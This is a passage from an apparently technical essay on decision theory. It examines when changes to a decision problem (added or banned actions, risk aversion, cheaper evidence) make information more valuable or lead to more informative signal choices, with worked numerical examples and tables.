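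| Options | Value of accuracy 0.75 | Value of accuracy 0.9 | Incremental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two guesses | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Two guesses or 0.7 for certain | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Two guesses or the bold bet | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

With the certain payment, she gets 0.7 without a signal and 0.75 with the weaker signal. The bold bet makes no difference at accuracy 0.75, because she is never sure enough to use it. At accuracy 0.9, she makes the bet half the time and expects 1 from it, instead of the 0.9 she would expect without it.

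The test also explains why doubling only the prize for guessing A could make evidence less valuable. That change amounts to adding a better guess of A, with an expected payoff of 2p. The better guess replaces the old one at every p, but it also replaces guessing B when p is between 1/3 and 1/2.

The smaller bet on A in the previous section fails this test, yet adding it lowered no signal's value at the even prior. No signal loses value if, after an addition, one of the decision-maker's old best actions at the prior is still best there, because the addition can then raise her expected payoff only at other beliefs. For example, someone who is 80% sure of A takes the certain payment of 0.7 only after seeing evidence against A. Adding that payment raises the value to her of the signal of accuracy 0.75 from 0 to 0.045. Similarly, a doctor who is confident that a hand is only sprained may gain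 more from a scan once the insurer covers the exercises.

Whitmeyer separates two effects that a change in the decision problem can have. It can alter how readily evidence changes what the decision-maker does, and how much the difference between her actions matters to her. Raising the stakes has only the second effect. Adding a refining action gives her one more way to respond to evidence and does not change the payoff differences between the old actions.

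### Adding several actions

Information becomes more valuable when someone gains several actions at once, each of which is refining or useless on its own. Let ψᵢ be the function that action i alone would add to V. With all the actions available, she uses the best of them at each belief, so the function added to V is the maximum of the ψᵢ. Each ψᵢ is convex, so their maximum is also convex.

If some of the actions are not refining on their own, we can check whether each new region lies inside an old one, as it must. Otherwise, as in the proof for one action, a single action would now be best at two beliefs where different actions used to be best, and a signal that distinguished those beliefs would lose all its value. This requirement holds after any change that leaves her with finitely many actions, and De Lara extends it to problems with infinitely many.

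But a finer division of the beliefs doesn't guarantee that information gains value. Suppose the decision-maker with the two guesses can now also hedge. One new action pays 0.7 in state A and 0.5 in state B, and the other pays 0.5 in A and 0.7 in B. She uses the first when p is between 0.5 and 0.625 and the second when p is between 0.375 and 0.5. This splits each old region in two, and she still changes her action when her belief crosses one half. But that change matters much less to her now, because the two hedges differ by only 0.2 in each state, while the two guesses differ by 1. At the even prior, the value of a signal of accuracy 0.6 falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

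Two new actions can also make information more valuable together when neither would alone. Suppose she gains two options, guessing A for a prize of 2 and guessing B for a prize of 2. Neither is refining, because each replaces both of the old guesses at some beliefs. Together they double the stakes, so every signal is worth twice as much.

This result depends on an exact match between the two prizes. If the prize for A is 2.02, she switches between the two guesses at p ≈ 0.4975, not one half. V̂ is then straight at one half, where V bends. At the even prior, a signal of accuracy 0.501 used to be worth 0.001 and is now worth nothing. Whitmeyer proves that the gain in the value of information survives every sufficiently small change in the new actions' payoffs if and only if each new action is either strictly worse than the old ones at every belief or refining with a region that doesn't touch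 any other old region. The bold bet meets this condition, since its region starts at 0.8 and the region for guessing B ends at 0.5.

### Removing actions

Taking actions away almost never makes every signal more valuable at every prior. Suppose a regulator bans an action that was strictly best at some beliefs but leaves one that was strictly best at others. The ban can't raise the decision-maker's payoff at any belief, so ψ is never positive. It is zero throughout the surviving action's region and negative inside the banned action's region. Take a prior inside the surviving action's region and a signal that moves her belief either into the banned action's region or to another point in the surviving action's region. ψ is zero at the prior, but its expected value after the signal is negative, so the ban makes the signal less valuable.

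The exception is a ban that removes every action she ever had a strict reason to use. If she could either take a certain payment of 1.2 or guess for a prize of 1, she would always take the payment, so no signal would be worth anything. Banning the payment leaves her with the guessing problem, in which signals have value.

Knowing the prior doesn't help much. At the even prior, banning the certain payment of 0.7 makes every signal at least as valuable, but only because the decision-maker is then exactly indifferent between the two guesses. The value of the signal with accuracy 0.75, for example, rises from 0.05 to 0.25. At a prior of 0.51, consider a signal that proves A 2% of the time and otherwise leaves her at one half. With the certain payment, it is worth 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 1 − 0.7 = 0.006. Without the payment, it is worth nothing, because guessing A is optimal after either result. Whitmeyer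 shows more generally that, away from the borders between regions, a ban that changes her value function can raise the value of every signal only if the action she falls back on was no better than her old choice in any state.

Yet at the prior of 0.51, the ban still raises the value of the signal of accuracy 0.75 from 0.05 to 0.24. Someone who knows which evidence is available can therefore use a ban to encourage learning. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) shows when this is worthwhile. In the model, a principal relies on an agent to gather evidence and act on it. They agree about the best action in each state, but only the agent bears the cost of gathering evidence, so he learns too little.

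Szalay's simplest example has three states, H, M and L, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and one suitable action for each. Each person gets 0 if the action suits the state, −4 if it is one step away and −16 if it is two steps away.

| Agent's options | Payoff without evidence | Payoff when he knows the state | Value of learning the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three actions | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Middle action banned | −7 | −1 | 6 |

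Without evidence the agent always wants the middle action, so the ban lowers his expected payoff by 4. If he knows the state, he wants that action only a quarter of the time, and the ban lowers his expected payoff by 1. The ban therefore raises the value of learning the state from 3 to 6, and if the cost of learning is between those values, he learns the state only under the ban. When the cost is between 3 and 4, the ban also raises the combined payoff of the principal and the agent, which is −2 minus the cost with the ban and −6 without it. The principal can compensate him with a fixed payment.

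In Szalay's general model, the agent can choose any action in an interval, and his effort determines the chance that he learns the state exactly rather than learning nothing. The best ban removes a symmetric range around the action he would choose without evidence. Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the loss is half the squared distance between the action and the state. Banning every action within 0.2 of zero raises an uninformed agent's expected loss by 0.02. It raises an informed agent's expected loss by only about 0.001, because he rarely wants a banned action, and when he does, a permitted one is usually close by. A wider ban therefore always leads to more effort, but the principal doesn't always gain from it. The principal gains from a small ban if the agent would already work fairly hard without one and would still respond to a stronger incentive. For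 one set of costs, Szalay finds that the best ban covers about 4.5% of the available actions.

To see how this fits with Whitmeyer's result, write h and l for the probabilities of H and L in the three-state example. The ban changes the agent's value function by

ψ = min(0, 8|h − l| − 4).

ψ is lowest when h = l, as at Szalay's prior, so no signal loses value for an agent with that prior. But ψ isn't convex, because it stops rising once h and l differ by 1/2. For an agent who gives H a probability of 3/4 and M a probability of 1/4, learning the state used to be worth 1, because he would switch to the middle action if the state was M. Under the ban he has no reason to switch, so learning the state is worth nothing to him. The ban encourages an undecided agent to learn and discourages one who already leans strongly one way.

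Whitmeyer explains the difference by whether the principal can tailor the ban to the agent. Szalay's principal knows the agent's prior and how he can learn, and so can design the ban around them. Whitmeyer's result has to hold for every prior and every signal, including those for which a given ban works worst. A principal who doesn't know the agent's prior or how he can learn can safely add refining actions instead. If the agent can buy one particular signal and shares the principal's payoffs, extra refining actions can only increase his willingness to buy it, and they also let him choose better afterwards.

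### Changing attitudes to risk

Greater risk aversion has no general effect on the value of information, even though evidence reduces uncertainty. A more risk-averse person evaluates the same outcomes with a more concave utility function, which usually moves the borders between regions, the beliefs at which she switches between actions. Her value function is then straight at some belief where the less risk-averse person's bends, so weak signals are worth less to her if that belief is her prior. Whitmeyer shows that even if greater risk aversion leaves the borders in place or divides the regions further, an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can undo this.

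*Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests* (Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues, 2020) works out the direction of the effect for a patient who may have a disease. Treatment helps the sick and harms the healthy, and a perfect test is available. Suppose a sick patient has 1 year of good health left without treatment and 4 with it, and a healthy patient has 16 without and 9 with. A patient who cares only about the average number of years accepts treatment without a test if the probability of disease is above 70%. A patient whose utility is the square root of the number of years accepts it above 50%. The table gives the number of healthy years each would give up for the test.

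| Probability of disease | Risk-neutral patient | Risk-averse patient |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.4 |

When the disease is rare, neither patient would accept treatment without the test. The test helps in the worst case, when the patient turns out to be sick, which narrows the range of outcomes. When the disease is common, both would accept treatment anyway, and the test helps only a patient who turns out to be healthy. This improves the best outcome and widens the range, which a risk-averse patient likes less. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that for any two patients who differ in risk aversion, the more risk-averse one values the test more up to some probability of disease and less above it.

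*Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information in Two-Action Decision Problems* shows the same pattern for two people deciding whether to accept an uncertain investment. If both would reject it without further evidence, the more risk-averse person values information less, because it is useful to her only if it leads her to take a gamble. If both would accept it, she values perfect information more, because it lets her avoid losses, but she may value partial information either more or less than the other person does.

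### Adding a second decision

Every change that passes the test at all priors has a common form. In *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, De Lara proves the following:

Every signal is worth at least as much in a new decision problem as in an old one, at every prior, if and only if the new problem has the same value function as a problem in which the agent makes the old decision and a second, independent one, and receives the sum of their payoffs.

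Both decisions concern the same state. They are independent in that the choice in one does not restrict the choice in the other or affect its payoff.

One direction is easy. Let N be the value function of the second decision. The decision-maker can choose optimally in each decision separately, so her value function for the pair is V + N. A signal is therefore worth its original value plus its value in the second decision, which is never negative.

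In the other direction, suppose every signal has gained or kept its value. Then ψ = V̂ − V is convex, and De Lara constructs a decision problem whose value function is ψ:

1. A continuous convex function is the upper limit of all the linear functions that never exceed it. ψ is continuous because V and V̂ are.
2. Turn each of these linear functions into an action. Its payoff in a state is the value of the function when that state is certain.
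3. At any belief p, the expected payoff of this action is then the value of the linear function at p.
4. The highest expected payoff available at p is therefore ψ(p).

So ψ is the value function of a decision problem, and V̂ = V + ψ is the value function of the old problem and this one together. The actual decision need not have two separate parts, as long as its value function is V̂.

The bold bet on A is an example. Adding it changed V by max(0, p − 0.8), which is the value function of someone who can accept or decline a side bet that pays 0.2 in state A and loses 0.8 in state B. Adding the bold bet is therefore equivalent to letting the decision-maker keep her two guesses and also take the side bet whenever p is above 0.8. The same holds for any refining action, because it always replaces a single existing action. The side bet's payoffs are the new action's payoffs minus those of the action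 it replaces.

No single side bet is equivalent to the certain payment of 0.7, because what she gains from the payment in each state depends on which guess she gives up. If she would have guessed A, taking the payment loses her 0.3 in state A and gains her 0.7 in state B. If she would have guessed B, she gains 0.7 in state A and loses 0.3 in state B.

This explains why new options have no general effect on the value of information. Choosing a new option usually means giving up an old one, whereas adding a second decision leaves the first choice as it was. De Lara's longer 2025 paper gives the example of someone at an unfamiliar restaurant who was going to order only a starter. If she can now order a dessert as well, and her enjoyment of one doesn't depend on the other, any information about the restaurant is worth at least as much to her as before. If she can order only one of the two, the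 information may be worth more or less than before.

Adding alternatives can have the same effect as adding a second decision if the alternatives include every combination of choices she would use. A second guess about the same state, for the same prize, gives her four combinations. She would never strictly prefer to guess A once and B once, so only guessing A twice and guessing B twice matter. These have the same payoffs as the two guesses with a prize of 2, which made information more valuable when added together but not when added separately. If only one were added, she could, for example, double her guess of A but not her guess of B.

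## Finding out whether a more informative signal will be chosen

Even if a change in payoffs makes every step to a more informative signal worth at least as much as before, the decision-maker may not choose a more informative signal.

### Signals on a single scale

The prediction is most reliable when, for any two available signals, one is more informative than the other. This holds for samples of different sizes, since anyone with 200 observations can discard half of them. It also holds for measuring instruments of different precision, because anyone can add noise to a precise reading.

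Suppose a surveyor has to estimate the depth of a layer of rock and loses k times the square of her error. Her prior is a normal distribution with variance 1. She can buy an instrument whose errors are normal with variance 1/h, where h is its precision. After a reading, the variance of her belief is 1/(1 + h), whatever the reading is. Her best estimate is the mean of her posterior, so her expected loss is k/(1 + h). If each unit of precision costs 1, her payoff is

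−k/(1 + h) − h.

The marginal payoff from precision is k/(1 + h)² − 1, which is zero at h = √k − 1. When k rises from 4 to 9, the best precision rises from 1 to 2. Raising precision from 1 to 2 changes her payoff by k/6 − 1, which is a loss of 1/3 when k is 4 and a gain of 1/2 when k is 9.

This change passes the convexity test. The surveyor's value function at any belief is −k times the variance of that belief, so the change adds −5 times the variance. This added term is convex because the variance of a mixture of two beliefs is at least the average of their variances.

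This is an instance of the case Jewitt studied, and the conclusion holds for any schedule of prices. Curello and Sinander also point to an older result by Diamond and Stiglitz (1974), which covers transforming the payoff by an increasing convex function instead of adding one to it. The choice then also becomes more informative if the distribution functions of any two available signals cross only once.

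Changing a test's settings does not necessarily make it more or less informative. For example, lowering the threshold at which a blood test counts as positive detects more sick people but also produces more false positives among healthy people. A positive result is then usually weaker evidence of illness and a negative result stronger evidence of health, so neither setting is more informative. Higher stakes may lead a clinic to change the threshold, but the convexity test does not determine whether the clinic will raise or lower it.

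### Choosing freely: never strictly less

Most investigations involve several choices. Yoder (2022), in *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers*, gives the example of a drug company planning a vaccine trial. It chooses the number of participants, whether the control group gets a placebo, and whether to count infections or only severe cases. A lawyer looking into a claim likewise decides which witnesses to question and which documents to seek.

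With so many possibilities, a convex addition to the value function still rules out one kind of response. Let F be an optimal signal under the old value function V, and G an optimal signal under V̂ = V + ψ, where ψ is convex. Suppose G is strictly less informative than F. Since each signal is optimal under its own payoffs,

E_F[V] − C(F) ≥ E_G[V] − C(G),

E_G[V̂] − C(G) ≥ E_F[V̂] − C(F).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves

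E_G[ψ] ≥ E_F[ψ].

But F is more informative and ψ is convex, so E_F[ψ] ≥ E_G[ψ]. The two expectations must therefore be equal, which means both of the original inequalities hold with equality. So F is still optimal under the new payoffs.

Because of ties, the decision-maker may still switch to a strictly less informative signal, but only if her old signal would have served her equally well. In the guessing problem, suppose the signal of accuracy 0.75 is free and the one of accuracy 0.9 costs 0.15, exactly its incremental value. She might buy the better signal at first, then take the free one after a fixed bonus that has no bearing on her guess is added to her payoff.

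Whitmeyer deals with ties by supposing that every new optimum is strictly less informative than F. Then F is no longer optimal, so the second inequality is strict, which gives a contradiction. This step is unnecessary if ψ is strictly convex, because E_F[ψ] is then strictly larger than E_G[ψ] whenever F is strictly more informative than G.

Denti notes that ties often arise when the cost of a signal, like its value, is an expectation over posteriors. The payoff is then linear in the distribution of posteriors, so any mixture of two optimal distributions is also optimal.

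Even without ties, the new signal and the old one may be unranked.

### Where the new posteriors can lie

We can conclude more if the decision-maker can choose any signal at a posterior-separable cost, C(F) = E_F[c] − c(prior). Her payoff is then, apart from a constant, the expectation of a function of beliefs, w = V − c.

Take an old optimal signal, and let q be an average of some of its posteriors p₁, …, pₙ with weights λ₁, …, λₙ. Then

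w(q) ≤ λ₁w(p₁) + … + λₙw(pₙ),

since otherwise she could have gained by moving a little probability from those posteriors to q. Now add a strictly convex function ψ to the payoff. Unless q coincides with the posteriors being averaged, ψ(q) is strictly below the average of ψ at those posteriors, so the inequality becomes strict for w + ψ. If a new signal led her to q, she could do better by splitting q into p₁, …, pₙ. No optimal signal therefore leads her there.

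Proposition 4 in Yoder uses this argument and holds for any finite number of states. After a strictly convex addition to the payoff, every new posterior lies outside the convex hull of the old posteriors (the set of their averages) or at one of its corners.

Denti assumes less about the change and reaches a weaker conclusion. According to Whitmeyer, Denti's result requires ψ to be convex everywhere, but it need only be strictly convex at the prior. The new posteriors then cannot all lie in the interior of the convex hull of the old ones. In both results, a stronger incentive to acquire information moves at least some beliefs further out.

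For an example with two states, return to the guessing problem with its even prior and let c(p) = 2(p − 1/2)². If the prize for a correct guess is k, a belief at distance x from one half gives a net payoff of

k/2 + kx − 2x²,

which is highest at x = k/4. With a prize of 1, she chooses posteriors of 0.25 and 0.75. With a prize of 1.6, she chooses 0.1 and 0.9.

### Two states

With two states, beliefs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the convex hull of the old posteriors is the interval from the lowest, l, to the highest, h. Yoder's result then implies that the new signal G is more informative than the old signal F.

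To see why, take any convex function φ and draw the straight line L that meets it at l and h. Between l and h, φ is never above the line, and outside that interval it is never below it. All of F's posteriors lie between l and h, while G's lie outside or at the ends. Therefore

E_F[φ] ≤ E_F[L] = E_G[L] ≤ E_G[φ].

The middle equality holds because L is linear and both signals have the same average posterior. Every convex function has at least as high an expectation under G as under F, so G is more informative.

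Whitmeyer shows in Proposition 3.6 that, with two states, V̂ − V is convex if and only if, for every prior, every cost in the standard family and every signal that was optimal under the old payoffs, some signal that is optimal under the new ones is at least as informative.

Yoder's result also excludes some signals that are more informative than the old one. The join of the test that can prove A and the test that can prove B is more informative than either test, but 30% of the time it leaves the decision-maker at the even prior. If she used one of those tests before the change, the even prior lies inside the range of her old posteriors. After a strictly convex addition, she would not choose the join because splitting that outcome further would be better.

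The two-state result depends on her being able to split or merge any posteriors, at a cost that is itself an expectation over posteriors. It does not follow from the Monotonicity Theorem, even though signals about two states form a lattice and single crossing holds, because, as Yoder points out, the payoff need not be quasisupermodular. Suppose each signal costs the average squared distance of its posteriors from one half. In the guessing problem with a prize of 1, moving from the meet of the two tests to the test that can prove B then raises the payoff by about 0.02, while moving from the test that can prove A to the join of the two tests lowers it by about 0.04. Curello and Sinander find that, in a model where the payoff depends only on the posterior mean, even the weakest condition of this type in the literature fails unless the interim payoff is concave or convex throughout. In those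 cases the answer is already known, because no information is optimal under a concave payoff and full information is optimal under a convex one.

If she cannot, a change in payoffs can make her switch to a signal that is neither more nor less informative, even with two states. Suppose only the two tests are on sale, the one that can prove B for 0.1 and the one that can prove A for 0.2. Neither is more informative than the other. In the guessing problem both are worth 0.35, so she buys the cheaper one. Suppose she also faces the earlier choice between staying out for 0 and acting, which gains 1 in state A and loses 9 in state B. Only the test that can prove A has any value in that choice, and it is worth another 0.35, so she switches to it.

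When c is the same function at every prior, the assumption about costs also has a consequence that Denti finds counterintuitive. Suppose someone is judging whether most of the dots on a screen are red, and finds it worthwhile to learn the answer for certain. If the stakes then rise slightly and she becomes almost sure of the answer before looking, these costs imply that she will still learn it for certain. Yet, as Denti notes, someone so sure might not bother to look at all.

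The quadratic cost above shows where this comes from. With a prize of 2, full revelation is optimal at every prior. It costs 0.5 at the even prior, but only 0.0198 at a prior of 99%, where it is worth 0.02. A laboratory's fee would not fall as the prior became more certain. The two-state result compares choices at a single prior, though, so the formula needs to hold only at that prior.

### Cheaper evidence and research contracts

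Lowering the cost of evidence has the same effect as adding a convex function to the payoff. If the cost function drops from θc to θ′c, the net payoff rises by (θ − θ′)c, which is convex. In the guessing problem with a prize of 1, reducing the cost from 2(p − 1/2)² to 1.25(p − 1/2)² moves the posteriors from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.1 and 0.9, just as raising the prize to 1.6 did.

Yoder uses this to study how a government or firm should pay a researcher whose costs it does not know. With two states, the best contract leads researchers with lower costs to run more informative experiments. But a low-cost researcher could pretend to have high costs and collect a larger payment. To make that less attractive, the government or firm asks every researcher except the one with the lowest costs for a less informative experiment than it would want if it knew their costs. The less informative experiment is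 a garbled version of the one it would want, so anyone else who relies on the results is also worse off.

The principal often sees only the result of an experiment, not how the researcher designed it. A client whose lawyer finds damning documents on the first day, for example, never learns how long the lawyer would otherwise have searched. Yoder proves that with two states the principal can base payment on the result alone and achieve the same outcome, at the same expected cost, as if it had observed the design. This works only because lower-cost researchers run more informative experiments, since payments based on results cannot induce a pattern in which they do not.

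*Contracting with Heterogeneous Researchers* (2023) extends the problem to any number of states. Researchers of a higher type still run costlier experiments under the best contract, but not necessarily more informative ones. In this setting, paying for results achieves the same outcome only if a monotonicity condition across types holds.

### Three or more states

Suppose there are three equally likely states, 1, 2 and 3. Signal A reveals whether the state is 1, and signal B reveals whether it is 3. The old task pays 1 for correctly judging whether the state is 1. The new task keeps this payoff and adds a second decision, which pays 2 for correctly judging whether the state is 3. No signal therefore becomes less valuable, and neither does moving from any signal to a more informative one.

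Without evidence, the decision-maker answers "no" to each question and is right two thirds of the time. With signal A, she always answers the question about state 1 correctly, so A is worth 1/3 in the old task. Signal B is worth nothing in that task, because even when it rules out state 3, states 1 and 2 are equally likely and she can do no better than answer "no". In the new task, A is still worth 1/3, B is worth 2/3 and full revelation is worth 1. The table shows each signal's value minus its price.

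| Signal and price | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0 | 0 |
| A for 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| B for 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.57 |
| Full revelation for 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.10 |
| Full revelation for 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

If full revelation costs 0.9, the decision-maker moves from A to B, neither of which is more informative than the other. After the switch, her evidence would be worthless to a colleague who relied on it to judge whether the state is 1. If full revelation costs 0.2, she moves from A to full revelation, which is more informative.

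Tests A and B could cost 0.1 each but 0.9 together if each uses up the same small tissue sample, because running both would then require another operation.

The two cases differ in whether the payoff is supermodular. The four options form a lattice. Full revelation is the join of A and B, since any signal that answers both questions identifies the state, and having no signal is their meet. The payoff is supermodular if full revelation and no signal together yield at least as much as A and B together. In either task, full revelation is worth as much as A and B combined, so the condition depends only on prices. It holds if full revelation costs no more than A and B together, which is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and Topkis's theorem then guarantees that the choice rises.

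At a price of 0.9, supermodularity fails. Once she has decided to buy B, adding A's answer costs another 0.8 and is worth only 1/3, so she gives it up, even though it is worth as much in the new task as in the old one. Supermodularity is sufficient here but not necessary. It also fails at a price of 0.3, yet she still moves from A to full revelation, because the extra answer costs 0.2, which is less than the 1/3 it is worth.

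Whitmeyer shows in Proposition 3.7 that a more regular cost function, with every signal available, would not prevent such sideways moves. With three or more states and finitely many actions, a change in payoffs guarantees a more informative choice for every prior and every cost in the standard family only in two trivial cases. Either the change leaves the value of every signal as it was, or no signal had any value before the change.

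The proof uses the geometry of the A and B example. In the triangle of beliefs, A's posteriors are the corner for state 1 and the midpoint of the opposite side, and B's are the corner for state 3 and the midpoint of the side opposite that. The two segments joining these pairs cross at the prior. For any change outside the trivial cases, Whitmeyer constructs a cost that leads from one arm of such a cross to the other:

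1. Add a linear function to V̂, which changes no signal's value, so that V̂ is above V at some beliefs and below it at others.
2. Find two pairs of beliefs whose connecting segments cross, with V higher at both beliefs in one pair and V̂ higher at both beliefs in the other.
3. Choose a strictly convex cost function c that touches the higher of the two value functions at these four beliefs and lies above both functions everywhere else.
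4. Let the prior be the point where the segments cross. Under the old payoffs, V − c is zero at the pair where V is higher and negative at all other beliefs, so the only optimal signal splits the prior between those two beliefs. Under the new payoffs, the only optimal signal uses the other pair.

This construction is impossible with two states, because all beliefs lie on one line and two segments that contain the prior must overlap instead of crossing.

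Yoder's result about posteriors still applies with three states, but it does not rule out the switch from A to B, because both of B's posteriors lie outside the segment between A's posteriors. It does rule out a switch to a strictly less informative signal.

Whitmeyer's proposition shows only that a sideways move is possible for some prior and some cost, not that such moves are common. An analyst who knows which signals are available and what they cost can compare them directly, as in the table.

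The lack of a lattice does not cause the failure either, since signals A and B have both a join and a meet, yet the decision-maker still switches between them, though neither is more informative, when full revelation is expensive. With more than two states, however, the lack of a lattice is a further obstacle. Scarsini and Müller, in *Stochastic order relations and lattices of probability measures*, find that distributions over numbers form a lattice under most of the usual orders, while distributions over points in several dimensions typically do not. This matters here because a belief about two states is a number, while a belief about three is a point in a triangle. Some families of distributions in several dimensions form lattices under strong conditions on how the components depend on each other.

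### Costs that are not simply subtracted

The proof that the choice never becomes strictly less informative relies on the costs cancelling when we add the two inequalities. Suppose instead that the change in payoffs also changes what signal F costs the decision-maker, from C(F) to Ĉ(F). If G is optimal after the change and F was optimal before it, the sum of the inequalities becomes

[Ĉ(F) − Ĉ(G)] − [C(F) − C(G)] ≥ E_F[ψ] − E_G[ψ].

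The left-hand side is the rise in the incremental cost of F over G, and the right-hand side is the rise in its incremental value. The decision maker can now switch to a strictly less informative signal if the incremental cost rises by at least as much as the incremental value.

The result still holds with a fixed budget that can be spent only on signals. Unspent money then has no other use, so we can treat every affordable signal as free and every other signal as infinitely expensive, both before and after the change. The proof still works because both inequalities compare affordable signals.

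The proof fails if signals and actions draw on the same budget. Suppose a researcher with an even prior has a grant of 1. A signal of accuracy 0.85 costs 0.3 and a signal of accuracy 0.95 costs 0.6. If she can only guess the state for a prize of 1, she buys the better signal. Now suppose she can also choose a bold project that pays 2 in state A, loses 3 in state B, and costs 0.5 of the grant to set up. Its expected payoff of 5p − 3 beats guessing A only when p is above 0.75, so the project is a refining action.

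But if she buys the better signal, she cannot afford the project and expects 0.95 from guessing. With the weaker signal, she can run the project whenever the evidence favours A. She then expects 1.25 half the time and 0.85 otherwise, which averages 1.05, so she switches to the weaker signal. If the money for the project came from elsewhere, the better signal would yield 1.35. The change adds a convex function to her value function only if she has bought the weaker signal, so the two inequalities no longer contain the same V̂.

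Other costs multiply the payoff. Chambers, Liu and Rehbeck (2020), in *Costly information acquisition*, study multiplicative costs as well as constraints and other nonseparable costs, and their framework allows for an unknown delay before the evidence arrives. If delay multiplies the payoff from signal F by a factor d(F), adding the two inequalities gives

d(G) E_G[ψ] ≥ d(F) E_F[ψ],

which convexity does not contradict if F is the slower signal.

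Even a fixed bonus can then change the choice. Suppose a signal of accuracy 0.95 arrives late enough to reduce the present value of any payment by a fifth, while one of accuracy 0.75 arrives at once. With a prize of 1 for a correct guess, the slow signal yields 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and the fast one 0.75, so the decision-maker waits. If she also receives 1 when she guesses, whether or not she is right, waiting yields 0.8 × 1.95 = 1.56 and guessing early yields 1.75, so she chooses the less informative signal. Denti notes that payments unrelated to the action don't affect the incentive to acquire information when costs are subtracted, but can affect it in the model of Chambers and colleagues.

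Now suppose a risk-averse buyer pays for signals out of her own wealth. Her utility is the square root of her final wealth, a correct guess pays 9, and a signal of accuracy 0.75 costs 2.25. If her wealth falls from 16 to 4, the difference in utility between a right and a wrong guess, before she pays for any signal, rises from 1 to about 1.61. Her new value function minus her old one is therefore convex.

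| Wealth | Value of the signal if it were free | Loss of utility from paying 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.250 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 0.401 | 0.414 |

She buys the signal when her wealth is 16 but not when it is 4. At the lower wealth, the signal adds 0.15 more to her utility, but paying the same price reduces her utility by 0.17 more.

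## When only the average of the posterior matters

With three or more states, Whitmeyer found that almost any rise in the value of information can lead someone to switch to a signal that is neither more nor less informative than the old one. That result allows the payoff to depend on the posterior in any way. Often, though, the payoff depends only on the posterior's average. A risk-neutral buyer, for example, values a product only by its expected quality. For such payoffs, Curello and Sinander find which changes lead someone to choose a more informative signal, whatever the prior.

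### The sender's problem

The state is now a number in a bounded range, such as a product's quality. A *sender* chooses a signal, and her interim payoff is u(m) when the posterior has mean m. She may be a seller deciding what a test will reveal to buyers, or she may be learning for herself, in which case u is her value function minus the cost of information. u can have any shape because it sums up whatever happens after the signal, including how other people respond.

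Suppose a product's quality is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller earns 0 if buyers expect a quality of 0, 3 if they expect 0.5 or 1, 7 if they expect 1.5, and 10 if they expect 2, and her earnings are linear between these points. If a test reveals only whether the quality is 2, buyers expect 0.5 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so she earns 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10 = 5.33 on average.

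A test that reveals the quality exactly makes the distribution of posterior means equal to the prior. Any other test merges some of these outcomes and replaces them with their average. The distribution of posterior means is then a *mean-preserving contraction* of the prior, the reverse of a mean-preserving spread. Conversely, every such contraction comes from some test, so the sender can in effect choose any of them.

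In this model, one signal is more informative than another if its distribution of posterior means is a mean-preserving spread of the other's. Everyone who cares only about the posterior mean then weakly prefers the more informative signal. Blackwell's order is stricter because people who care about other features of the posterior must also weakly prefer it.

### A lattice for any number of states

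Let F(m) be the probability that the posterior mean is at most m, and integrate it:

C_F(x) = ∫₀ˣ F(m) dm = E_F[max(0, x − m)].

The second expression is the average amount by which the posterior mean falls short of x. If two signals have the same mean, one is less informative than the other exactly when its curve C is nowhere above the other's. The feasible curves are the convex ones with slopes between 0 and 1 that lie on or below the prior's curve and meet it at both ends.

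Joins and meets are now easy to find. The larger of two convex functions at each point is itself convex, so it is the curve of the join. The smaller of the two may not be convex, so the meet has the highest convex curve that lies on or below both, called the convex envelope of their minimum. For the product with three qualities, this gives:

| Signal | C(0.5) | C(1) | C(1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals only whether quality is 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
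| Reveals only whether quality is 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Join: reveals quality exactly | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Meet: means of 0.5 and 1.5, equally likely | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Ordered in this way, signals form a lattice for any number of states, not just two.

But the classical theorems also need the payoff to be supermodular, or to meet a weaker version of that condition. The seller's payoff fails one such version, quasisupermodularity. She earns 5 on average from the meet and 5.33 from revealing only whether quality is 2, so quasisupermodularity would require her to earn more from full revelation than from revealing only whether quality is 0. She actually earns less, 4.33 compared with 4.67. As the previous section mentioned, even the weakest condition of this type holds for every prior only if u is concave or convex throughout, at least for smooth payoffs.

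### Coarse convexity

Any costs of information are already part of u, so the change in payoffs does not have to work for every unknown cost. A condition weaker than adding a convex function is therefore enough. Call v *coarsely more convex* than u if the following holds for every x < y. Whenever

u(αx + (1 − α)y) ≤ αu(x) + (1 − α)u(y) for every α between 0 and 1,

the same inequalities hold for v, and v's inequality is strict at every α where u's is strict. In other words, if the graph of u lies on or below the straight line joining two of its points, the graph of v must lie on or below the line joining its own points at x and y. Nothing is required of v over an interval where u rises above its line anywhere.

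A simple test covers most applications. Suppose v(m) = Φ(u(m), m), where Φ is convex and strictly increasing in its first argument. Take an interval on which u lies on or below its line, and let z = αx + (1 − α)y. Then

v(z) = Φ(u(z), z) ≤ Φ(αu(x) + (1 − α)u(y), z) ≤ αv(x) + (1 − α)v(y).

The first inequality holds because Φ is increasing in its first argument, and it is strict if u(z) is strictly below the line. The second holds because Φ is convex.

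Setting Φ(k, m) = k + ψ(m), with ψ convex, gives the familiar case of adding a convex function. Setting Φ(k, m) = φ(k), with φ convex and strictly increasing, makes the sender less averse to risk. The second case includes changes that the first does not, such as halving a strictly convex payoff, which subtracts a convex function from it but leaves the sender's ranking of signals unchanged.

The sender may also start to care more about the receiver. Suppose she adds ρ > 0 times his expected payoff to her own, and he still chooses the action that is best for himself. His payoff is a value function and therefore convex, so the sender's payoff becomes coarsely more convex. This can fail if she mainly wants to spare him very bad outcomes and so adds a concave function of his payoff instead.

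### No less information

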